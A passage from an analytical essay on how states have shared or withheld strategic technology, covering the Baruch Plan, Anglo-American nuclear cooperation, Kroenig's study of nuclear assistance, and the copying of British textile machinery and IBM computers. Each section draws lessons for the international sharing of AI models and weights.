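One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, examines cables exchanged that autumn between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov. American delegates had complained that the Soviet proposals lacked any provision for control. Molotov asked to add special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet veto applied, and Stalin agreed two days later. A Soviet scientific adviser had already warned that seeming to oppose verification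 weakened the Soviet position. Holloway concludes that Stalin followed the talks closely to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, not necessarily because he wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. That recollection is late, but it fits the crash programme Stalin had ordered in August 1945.

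Critics at the time blamed the order of steps, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and nuclear plants while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, told Truman in July 1946 that Moscow's only two cards were American ignorance of Soviet uranium and of Soviet scientific progress, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages having given up very little.

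Disclosing the information was also dangerous for the Soviet Union. Several American generals favoured attacking it before it had the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was not a militarist, argued that America should at least threaten war. A survey of Soviet nuclear plants would have given American planners a list of targets. The Soviet concession was also harder to reverse, because the United States could restart a bomb factory, but the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its plants secret again once American officials knew them.

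The Soviet sequence of steps, like the American one, required the other government to take the larger risk first. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within months, with no inspectors in place to discover whether Soviet scientists were building their own. It had sent most of its army home and was counting on the bomb to offset Soviet forces in Europe.

These explanations are compatible. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to sink the plan, and that Moscow would have seen inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington as a mortal threat. They also find that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The case that Stalin would have refused any offer is stronger, because the cables contain no sign that he was holding out for better terms. But Washington never offered terms that exposed both sides equally, so whether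 he would have refused them is a guess. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a rival will reject every offer to share, but better evidence against offers that require the rival to disclose its secrets first. It is also weak evidence against Walt's theory that reassurance reduces resistance, because the plan offered Soviet leaders little reassurance.

### How Britain lost its access

Britain had a better claim to American help than any other country because it had started the first organised bomb programme, then moved its scientists and results into the American one. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 set the terms. It promised "full and effective interchange" in scientific research, according to a State Department memorandum by Arneson in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Exchanges about large plants needed separate approval, and the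 American president would decide what commercial benefit Britain received after the war. Peter Hennessy writes in the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* that the president and the prime minister both had to consent before either country used the bomb.

Roosevelt and Churchill went further in a memorandum they agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944. It said that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. But these were private promises between two leaders. Roosevelt died in April 1945, voters removed Churchill from office in July, and Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

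In November 1945 their successors, Truman and the British prime minister Clement Attlee, tried again. With Mackenzie King of Canada, they signed a short statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain then asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that he had understood those words to mean only basic science. American officials also worried that reactors in Britain would be vulnerable in a war. They added that a new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, where it could complicate the talks over Washington's offer of international control to the Soviet Union.

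Congress settled the matter with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. By the time Truman signed it in August 1946, passing on "restricted data" could carry the death penalty, according to Andrew Brown, a biographer of nuclear scientists. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken that February, and one of the spies was a British physicist. Many Americans also believed that a single atomic "secret" would let anyone build a bomb. Scientists repeatedly explained, with little effect, that the basic physics was public and that the hard part was having the necessary industry and expertise.

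The British felt cheated. In 1951, one member of parliament was still complaining that Britain had handed America "a great national asset" during the war (Hansard, 1951).

### The British bomb and the return of sharing

On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. Britain was close to bankruptcy, and the spending ministers' absence was no coincidence, according to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022). An official recalled in 1982 that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", though the minutes record his views more soberly. The ministers also had a military reason. NATO did not exist until 1949 and no treaty obliged the United States to defend Britain, so Britain could be certain of an atomic deterrent only if it owned one.

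The decision was realistic because scientists were coming home to Britain from Los Alamos with detailed knowledge of the American bomb, and because Britain had uranium. Under an arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split newly available ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short.

The United States wanted uranium ore, so it resumed negotiations with Britain before Britain had a bomb. Under the *modus vivendi*, a deal of January 1948, the United States obtained most of the uranium and the two countries resumed exchanges in nine technical fields. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right to a say in how American bombs were used. Arneson concedes that the United States then shared less than Britain would have liked. In 1949 the governments discussed combining their programmes, but the talks failed after British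 police arrested the spy Klaus Fuchs in February 1950.

Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, but that alone did not restore full sharing with the United States. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed American officials to tell allies about the effects of weapons and some of their outward features, but not how to design them. By then the United States and the Soviet Union were testing far more powerful hydrogen weapons, and Britain set out to match them. Its first attempts, in the Pacific in spring 1957, fell short of the intended yield. A test on 8 November reached about 1.8 megatons, more than a hundred times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

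On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Later that month President Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. He made that promise two weeks before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test, which complicates the story that the bomb won Washington over. Fear of Soviet progress gave Washington a reason to pool Western science, and Britain's years of work made it a useful partner.

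In the summer of 1958, Congress passed an amendment that allowed the sharing of weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified, and the two governments signed the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. The condition had some logic, because an ally with its own bomb has fewer secrets left to learn, so sharing with it adds less to the risk of proliferation, and it has discoveries of its own to offer in return. But the rule also showed every other ally that it would have to build a bomb before it could obtain American help.

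Access to American technology changed what Britain built. Britain adopted an American warhead design, and in 1962 it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines. It kept its bomb but became much more dependent on American technology, which suggests that sharing can limit an ally's independent effort even when it comes too late to prevent one.

### France, West Germany and Italy

France's exclusion began earlier, under wartime agreements that barred Britain and the United States from passing atomic information to a third country without each other's consent. A few French physicists nevertheless worked on the Canadian part of the project and took what they learned back to France. Charles de Gaulle's government founded an atomic energy commission in October 1945, ten months before the McMahon Act.

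For years France's nuclear work was officially civilian, though the reactors that parliament approved in 1952 could supply plutonium for bombs. The military programme took shape after two shocks. In the spring of 1954 the United States declined to rescue a besieged French army at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Secret weapons work began after a meeting that Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France held that December. In 1956 the United States pressured Britain into abandoning its joint invasion of Egypt with France. Britain responded by repairing its relations with Washington, but many French politicians concluded that American protection was unreliable.

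France also tried to share the cost with West Germany and Italy. In November 1957 the three countries' defence ministers signed a secret protocol on joint arms research that covered nuclear energy, and in April 1958 they agreed to finance a uranium enrichment plant in France, with France and West Germany each paying 45 per cent and Italy 10. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its own soil, and a share in a French plant would not break that promise. But de Gaulle returned to power in June and ended the arrangement within weeks, because he wanted a bomb that France alone controlled. France knew more than its partners and had less need to share its knowledge once it was willing to pay the full cost.

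France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960, but it received no agreement like Britain's. American officials began to help French weapon designers only in the 1970s, and in secret. By then de Gaulle had taken French forces out of NATO's joint command, though France remained in the alliance.

### Did exclusion cause the allied bombs?

The United States shut Britain and France out of its nuclear weapons work, but both built their own weapons and eventually regained some American help. Neither sided with the Soviet Union, because it was closer and more threatening than the United States. Walt's theory explains this better than Waltz's, since both countries armed themselves while staying allied with the strongest state. Their own weapons let them depend less on the United States without losing its protection.

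Exclusion may have mattered less than this sequence implies, because Britain and France might have built the bomb anyway. British officials began contingency planning for plutonium production in September 1945, almost a year before the McMahon Act. That November, Churchill told parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. Bevin and de Gaulle both thought a great power ought to have the bomb. Britain kept its own programme after 1958, when it could have relied on American weapons alone, and France kept its programme after 1960.

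Canada had taken part in the wartime project, and the McMahon Act shut it out too. It had plenty of uranium and, from 1947, a reactor that made plutonium, but it never built a bomb. West Germany and Italy didn't build one either. They hosted American bombs that their own aircraft could carry in wartime if Washington released them, and they later signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A capable ally could therefore accept exclusion if it felt sufficiently protected and had no claim to great-power status, or if, like West Germany, it faced strong outside pressure not to build a bomb.

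American exclusion probably did not create the British and French wish for a bomb, but it removed the alternatives, such as a joint programme or a guaranteed share of American weapons, and gave supporters of a national bomb their best argument. Full sharing after 1945 might have led to a smaller British programme more closely tied to the American one, as happened after 1958. It seems less likely that sharing would have prevented a British programme altogether, and the evidence that American generosity would have made a difference in France is even weaker.

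### What carries over to AI

The order of steps would be a problem for any agreement to share or limit AI, including current proposals to share its benefits. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons, whose tests other countries can detect from abroad. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but an inspector who could confirm what a company was training there might also learn its algorithmic secrets, and nobody could take that knowledge back. Governments in 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, while governments today may have to decide about AI before any comparable demonstration of what it can do.

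For allies, the British case suggests that a scarce input can provide bargaining power well before a country has a finished weapon. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, is in a somewhat similar position to Britain in 1947, when Britain held stocks of uranium ore. Britain's bargain is also a warning, because it gave up most of the ore in return for exchanges that the United States could keep as narrow as it liked.

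An ally would find it harder to regain access to AI by building its own than Britain did with the bomb. One successful test proved that Britain had a bomb, and a small arsenal could deter an enemy even though the American one was many times larger. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more AI capability stops being useful, so an ally might spend heavily, trail by two years and still need the leader's models. But foreign customers who lost access to American models in June 2026 could download open-weight ones, whereas Britain had no second supplier in 1946.

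## Why states have helped others to build nuclear weapons

Unlike Britain in 1946, several later governments that wanted a bomb found another country willing to help. Between 1958 and 2002, six countries helped twelve others with bomb designs, bomb material or the plants that make it. This seems reckless, since a recipient might use the weapon against its supplier. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, argued that suppliers were mostly trying to constrain a stronger rival, rather than to make money, as was usually assumed.

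### What Kroenig counted

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, studied what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. It takes three forms: help designing and building weapons, significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and help building plants that could produce either. He left out research and power reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges, and the bombers and missiles that carry weapons. He required at least two sources for every case. The list below comes from a companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), with an added column on what became of each recipient's efforts. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

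| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Type of help | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | None |
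| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None known |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | 2006 |

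Kroenig paired each country able to supply such help between 1951 and 2000 with its possible recipients, and asked what distinguished the few pairs in which a transfer took place. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) gives his three main findings. The more powerful a state was relative to a possible recipient, the less likely it was to help. It was more likely to help a country with which it shared an enemy, and less likely to help anyone if it was vulnerable to pressure from a superpower. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also supplied less, while economic motives seemed to matter little.

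The reasoning behind these findings is that a new nuclear arsenal harms powerful states more than weak ones. In a Cato Institute talk on *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2010) defined a powerful state as one that could put troops on the other country's soil. If that country acquires a bomb, the powerful state can no longer safely invade it or credibly threaten to. It may be dragged into regional crises, it has to spend money and attention on watching the new arsenal, and its promises of protection are worth less to allies who could arm themselves. A state that could never have invaded has none of these problems. It may even gain if the new bomb constrains a rival that it could not restrain alone.

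Kroenig predicted from this that Washington would struggle to win help from Russia and China against Iran's nuclear programme, because an Iranian bomb would hurt the United States far more than either of them. The record since is mixed. Russia and China have protected Iran in various ways, but both voted for United Nations sanctions on it in June 2010 and signed the 2015 agreement that limited its programme.

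### How much the help was worth

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig estimated that sensitive assistance raised a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent. The increase was more than 1,200 per cent when he compared recipients only with the non-recipients most like them in wealth, industry and security. A country's own industry mattered even more. Countries that made their own steel and could generate over 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about thirty times the chance of those below that threshold.

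These figures are less precise than they look. Only nine countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 2000, three of them with sensitive assistance, and most of the recipients in the table never built one. Suppliers may also have chosen partners that were already determined to succeed, and matching countries on wealth or industry cannot fully correct for that.

Past nuclear programmes suggest that help matters partly because a willing supplier can send people as well as documents. Stolen information alone did little to speed up Soviet uranium enrichment. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it in metal cylinders at around 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often lose control of them. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Iraq, which had much less help, failed with several enrichment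 methods between 1981 and 1991, at a cost of billions of dollars.

### Soviet aid to China

The Soviet Union first offered China protection. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, in early 1950 Stalin showed Mao Zedong a film of the first Soviet atomic test and indicated that Soviet weapons could protect China too. Nikita Khrushchev went further in 1954, agreeing to help China with peaceful nuclear energy because he wanted Mao's political support in the power struggle after Stalin's death. The Soviet Union built a research reactor, helped look for uranium and trained Chinese scientists. Mao intended from the start to use all this help as the basis for a weapons programme.

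In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt by colleagues to remove him, and Mao promptly backed him. Shen and Xia see the nuclear aid that followed as Mao's reward. According to the Wilson Center, an accord of 15 October 1957 called for the Soviet Union to supply a prototype atomic bomb, missiles and related technology. Soviet officials then sent key components for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and for plutonium reprocessing at Jiuquan. In June 1958 a Soviet delegation came to Beijing to explain to Chinese scientists "how a nuclear weapon is made", according to the Nuclear Museum. China reciprocated partly by supporting Soviet disarmament proposals, and stopped when the technical help did, as the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* recounts.

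The Soviet Union never delivered the prototype bomb to China. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island off its coast held by the rival government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. China also failed to hand over a captured American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership sent a *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959) refusing to provide the sample bomb and its technical data. The letter gave a different reason, that news of the transfer would endanger the arms talks in Geneva. It also repeated Stalin's offer, promising that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp in a war (Wilson Center translation). The last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960.

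Soviet help to China is the hardest of the transfers for Kroenig's theory to explain, because the Soviet Union had a long border with China and could have invaded it. He answers that the two countries shared an enemy, and that Moscow feared an American attack on China after the Jinmen crisis and wanted to strengthen its ally. That may help to explain why components kept arriving in 1959, but Khrushchev had promised the bomb ten months before the crisis, and in Shen and Xia's account the crisis made him less willing to help. Another historian, Victor Gobarev, thinks that Khrushchev acted out of a romantic belief in world revolution until he realised that Mao might aim the weapons at the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia reject that motive, but in both accounts Soviet policy changed as the friendship weakened, while Soviet military superiority over China stayed much the same. A later article by Kroenig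 tests his theory against a rival theory based on friendship, in which states oppose their enemies getting the bomb but worry much less about their friends getting it.

The Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear help to China halfway, which neither prevented a Chinese bomb nor preserved the alliance. The withdrawal delayed many Chinese projects, but China already had the basis of a nuclear industry and tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia think the withdrawal may have strengthened Mao's determination to have an independent arsenal. By the late 1960s Soviet leaders were considering an attack on that arsenal.

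### French aid to Israel

In 1958 Israel's nuclear programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Over the next seven years France built Israel a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona in the Negev desert, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon.

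The shared enemy was Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser, who supported the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria and led the Arab states opposed to Israel. The failed invasion of Egypt in 1956 had also shown that France could no longer impose its will in the region alone. Leon Sigal, who reviewed Kroenig's 2010 book for Pacific Affairs, mentions France's reduced reach as support for the theory, since it meant that an Israeli bomb would constrain France less and that France had more use for a partner that could tie Egypt down.

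France's relationship with the United States is harder to reconcile with this explanation. *Exporting the Bomb*, George Michael's review of the same book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, explains that a nuclear-armed France was not vulnerable to American pressure. But France had no bomb until February 1960, after it began helping Israel, and it belonged to an alliance that depended on American protection. It went ahead anyway, perhaps because Washington did not press very hard. Kroenig writes that by the time American intelligence understood the scale of the project, the United States could do little about it. But Sigal dates the first detection to early 1958, years before Israel had a weapon. President Kennedy later warned Israel that American support could be "seriously jeopardized", then settled for occasional one-day visits to Dimona. The Israelis controlled these visits tightly enough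 to keep the underground reprocessing plant hidden.

Charles de Gaulle also had doubts about the arrangement with Israel, which he had inherited. In 1960 he tried to end his government's part in it, but a compromise let French companies finish the work. Unlike the Soviet Union, France had not armed a neighbour, and an Israeli bomb never threatened it. But the project did affect the region, and Sigal argues that Nasser provoked the war of 1967 partly in the hope of destroying Dimona before Israel had a weapon.

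### Chinese aid to Pakistan

Between 1981 and 1986, China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design. Michael writes that the uranium amounted to 50 kilograms and that the collaboration lasted into the early 1990s. Experts believe that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing an implosion weapon without the Chinese drawings. According to Kroenig, Pakistan assembled its first bomb in 1990. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

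All three of his findings fit this transfer. China could not easily have projected power into Pakistan, it depended on neither superpower, and both countries regarded India and the Soviet Union as enemies. Pakistan worried more about India, and a Pakistani bomb would force India to defend against Pakistan to its west as well as China to its north. In return, China also received centrifuge knowledge from A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's enrichment work and had stolen advanced centrifuge designs in Europe.

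China seems not to have regretted helping Pakistan, which is still a close partner, but it became much more cautious about helping others. Kroenig argues that once China had a modern military and interests abroad, it began to worry, as the United States does, that other countries' nuclear weapons might limit what it could do. This is plausible, but during the same years China was also becoming more dependent on trade with the United States, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Any of these changes could have made it more cautious.

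The Chinese design later spread beyond Pakistan. From 1987 to 2002 Khan and his associates supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and some of the bomb documents that Libya surrendered when it gave up its programme were in Chinese. Soviet help to China therefore contributed indirectly, through Pakistan, to programmes in countries that Khrushchev never chose to help.

### Money, influence and loss of control

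Kroenig found that suppliers often gave sensitive technology away for little or nothing, which is hard to explain if they wanted money. Michael thinks Kroenig underrates the profit motive. North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's help to Iran look largely commercial to him, and money kept Khan's network working together. Part of this disagreement is about what the statistics can detect. They can show that countries that were poor or eager for trade were no more likely to become suppliers, but not whether the officials and engineers who carried out a particular transfer expected to profit.

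A supplier may also want influence over the recipient. Matthew Fuhrmann argues this about civilian nuclear technology in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, which says that states export it to support their allies and the enemies of their enemies. He also finds that civilian help makes countries more willing to start weapons programmes and more likely to acquire bombs, whereas Kroenig found no sign that it contributes to proliferation. If Fuhrmann is right, Kroenig's data lack much of the relevant assistance, including the reactor and training that Khrushchev gave Mao as peaceful aid. Khrushchev did gain influence over Mao, but only while the deliveries continued.

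Nuclear help may also come from people whom the government does not control. Pakistani officials deny having authorised Khan's exports. Kroenig believes that the state at least tacitly approved, and he points to a motive. Pakistan felt abandoned by the United States after the Soviet army left Afghanistan in 1989, faced American sanctions after its 1998 tests, and came to see the United States as a rival. Arming Iran, Libya and North Korea made trouble for that rival. The exports stopped after a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was seized in 2003, when Pakistan was again an American partner. The timing is consistent with Kroenig's account, though exposure alone might have ended the trade. Even if the government approved of the exports in general, it might not have known about every customer. Khan bought parts from firms in several countries, so no single supplier had to see itself as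 selling a bomb programme. Carnegie (2010) lists firms and illicit networks alongside states as sources of nuclear help.

Sigal's main objection is that there are too few cases to support any general theory. The table contains fourteen pairs of supplier and recipient, and France is the supplier in five of them, so a few decisions in Paris strongly affect the result. Thousands of yearly observations of countries that received nothing cannot make up for that. The definition of assistance reduces the number of cases further by excluding American cooperation with Britain and France, on the grounds that both already had the bomb and that the help concerned delivery vehicles, although the United States did share warhead designs with Britain after 1958. The statistics are best read as a summary of the histories rather than as independent proof. In all three major transfers, the supplier and recipient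 shared an enemy. The claim that states don't help countries they could invade does not fit the Soviet case until relations between the two countries worsened.

### What this predicts for AI

By Kroenig's reasoning, the leader in AI would be the country most reluctant to let advanced models spread. The runner-up would be more willing to share, especially with states whose added strength would constrain the leader more than the runner-up. China has published the weights of many of its best models and founded an international AI cooperation body. Both are consistent with this reasoning, but a company that wants customers and outside developers has its own reasons to publish. A better test would be whether China shares less AI technology as its power abroad grows, as happened with its nuclear exports.

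A copied model would constrain the leader differently from a bomb. A small country cannot use a very good model to threaten to destroy a city, so it could not deter the leader unless the model gave it something like a cyberattack that the leader cannot stop. For now, the leader would mostly lose commercial and diplomatic leverage, because a government that can run a Chinese model in its own data centre has less to fear from America cutting off its access. Sharing a model is therefore safer for the runner-up than helping neighbouring China develop nuclear weapons was for Khrushchev.

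A state that publishes a model also gives up the choice of recipient, on which the nuclear strategy relied. China could help Pakistan without helping India, but both can download an open-weight model. A runner-up that wanted to strengthen only its enemy's enemies would send them the weights privately. Publishing the weights makes strategic sense if the leader loses more than the publisher when everybody has the model. This is more likely for a model that writes good business software than for one that finds ways to hack into power stations. If runners-up follow this logic, they will release commercially useful models openly and become more secretive about dangerous ones.

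Nuclear suppliers could stop helping partway, but a state that shares an AI model's weights can't take them back. Khrushchev could change his mind because his aid consisted of machinery, shipments and advisers spread over several years. A model arrives complete, and copying it costs almost nothing, so the recipient can give others a perfect copy and keep its own. A cautious giver would therefore have to consider whom its recipient might help, and whom they might help in turn. Unauthorised transfers would also be easier. Khan needed factories and a ship, while an employee with access to the weights might need only a storage drive. The giver can still keep some control by withholding chips and training methods.

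A runner-up in AI could also sell access to its models and keep the weights at home. The nearest nuclear equivalent was the Soviet promise to protect China, which Stalin made in 1950 and his successors repeated while refusing Mao the bomb. The promise did not satisfy Mao. Access to AI is a better substitute for ownership because the customer can use it every day and see that it works, but the supplier can still withdraw it. A runner-up would probably offer access first and hand over its best weights only to a partner that had another possible supplier or something valuable to trade, as Khan had with his centrifuge designs.

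A leading state can discourage countries that depend on it from sharing sensitive technology. In 1985 Argentina, which belonged to a regional defence treaty with the United States, dropped a plan to provide Libya with reprocessing technology after Washington objected. A government that relies on American chips or protection would have similar reasons not to pass advanced AI models to Washington's rivals. That restraint lasts only as long as the dependence does. Kroenig warned in 2008 that the end of an alliance can create a new nuclear supplier, citing North Korea after the Soviet collapse. If the United States cut a capable country off from its AI, that country would have one less reason not to share the AI it already had.

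## When copying a leader's technology works: British machines and Soviet-bloc computers

The technology behind an economic lead is usually spread across thousands of workplaces, unlike the atomic bomb, which was one device that governments built in secret, and a follower has to keep copying it for decades. Britain led the world in textile machinery from the 1770s and passed laws to try to keep the machines and the people who understood them at home, but American and continental European manufacturers obtained both and improved the machines. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet bloc copied Western computers on a far larger scale but stayed a decade or more behind.

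### British machines abroad

Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. Parliament had made it a crime in 1719 to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and from 1750 a recruiter risked a fine of £500 and a year in prison for each worker. In 1774 Parliament also banned exports of cotton and linen machinery. The restrictions on skilled workers lasted until 1824 and those on machinery until 1843, though from 1825 the government could license machinery exports.

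Britain could stop shipments of machinery more easily than it could stop people from leaving. In 1787 Tench Coxe, a Philadelphia merchant, had an agent in England commission brass models of Arkwright's machines, but British officials seized them. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, bought spinning machines that American mechanics had built from partial knowledge of the British ones, but nobody could make them work properly.

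Samuel Slater knew how to build the machines, repair them and run a mill, having served his apprenticeship under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Arkwright's. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York without revealing his trade or carrying any drawings. He told Brown that Brown's machines were useless, rebuilt them with the help of local ironworkers, and had them spinning by December 1790, nearly twenty years after Arkwright's mill at Cromford was founded.

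Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, brought back the next important machine, the power loom, which wove cloth mechanically. He toured British mills between 1810 and 1812 and memorised what he could of the loom's design. He could not build one from memory alone, so he and a gifted mechanic, Paul Moody, worked out the rest by experiment. Their mill at Waltham, Massachusetts, was weaving cloth by early 1815. American agents also travelled around Britain looking for workers who could run and maintain the machines, according to the historian Doron Ben-Atar, quoted in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), a study mainly of East German spying.

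The technology reached the Continent in much the same way. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann opened a mill called Cromford near Düsseldorf in the 1780s, with smuggled parts and a worker who knew the machines. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building textile machinery in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his son John founded one of Europe's largest engineering works. The historian David Landes estimated that by 1825 at least two thousand skilled British workers were on the Continent.

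Americans improved the British machines to suit New England, where labour was scarce and expensive and mill owners therefore wanted machines that ran fast and needed little skill. The Waltham mill put spinning and weaving in one building, whereas British firms often did only one or the other. In 1828 John Thorp of Rhode Island patented ring spinning, which was easier to operate than the spinning mules common in Britain and eventually replaced them in most of the world. New England also had carpenters, smiths and clockmakers who could alter a machine once somebody had shown them a working one.

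The British bans probably slowed the spread of the machines, though war and the shortage of capital abroad did too. Britain remained the world's largest cotton manufacturer throughout the nineteenth century, so losing its secrets did not quickly end its lead. Parliament gave up the bans partly because they were hard to enforce and partly because British machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

### Why the Soviet Union copied IBM

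In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Before then, customers who moved to a bigger computer often had to rewrite their software. Soviet institutes had a worse version of this problem because they had designed many incompatible computers and had little software to share.

The Soviet government decided in the late 1960s to build a family of machines compatible with the System/360. Several leading designers objected, including Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 was a fast and original computer. Some preferred to work with the British manufacturer ICL. In December 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to divide the work on the new family, which they called the Unified System.

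The Soviet bloc had good reason to copy IBM's System/360. Writing software took years of skilled work, and a compatible machine could run programs that IBM and its customers had already written. But Soviet engineers still had to reproduce the hardware with their own less reliable components and without IBM's help. The first Unified System computers went into production around 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the System/360 and two years after it announced the successor, the System/370.

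Compatibility also tied the next generation to IBM, because Soviet engineers had to copy the System/370 to run newer American software. They could not begin until IBM had finished it, so they started each generation several years late and would have fallen further behind if IBM had sped up. Some military projects still produced original designs, but many Soviet engineers spent their careers working out IBM's solutions instead of developing their own.

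The Soviet Union had done better with earlier copies. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy in the White House in the 1970s and 1980s, mentions the American B-29 bomber and the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine, whose copy powered the MiG-15 fighter. He also credits Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had belonged to the Rosenberg spy ring, with setting up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. Barr and Sarant resemble Slater, except that they left the West around 1950, several years before anyone had made an integrated circuit, so they brought good training but no experience of making the chips that later mattered.

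### Export controls and the Farewell documents

The United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. It first controlled arms and nuclear technology, and later added civilian products with possible military uses. In 1974 President Nixon approved new guidelines for computer exports, based on a study led by Weiss. The guidelines allowed somewhat more powerful machines than before, but prohibited exports of the largest ones, which could help to design nuclear weapons or break codes. They also restricted exports of the technology for making computers.

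Moscow had already expanded its spying in 1970, when it created Directorate T, a KGB branch for scientific and technical intelligence. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, joined the official delegations that began touring American companies in 1972. About a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

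Western governments learned the scale of the programme in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called "Farewell", handed over some 4,000 documents. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and showed that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements, in fields including radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

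Even this much successful theft did not close the gap in computing. Weiss writes that the Soviet Union trailed the West by more than a decade in computers and microelectronics during the 1970s. Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the lag at 15 years. These are rough judgements, and the lag might have been longer without the spying, but they show no sign of the Soviet Union catching up. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) adds that Soviet acquisitions often ended in technical dead ends. Weiss blames the factories, where managers had trouble turning laboratory results into products and quality control was poor.

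The CIA also learned from the documents what Line X still wanted. In January 1982, Weiss proposed that American intelligence supply it with altered versions that would look genuine but fail later. He reports that defective computer chips went into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines onto a gas pipeline, and that Moscow never discovered the operation. Weiss had an interest in the operation's reputation, and little independent evidence supports the more dramatic claims. But his reasoning was sound, because if Moscow had found out, it would have had to distrust everything else Line X had collected.

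NATO governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. Soviet industry had come to depend on a supply of Western designs that other governments could cut off within months.

### What spying was worth to East Germany

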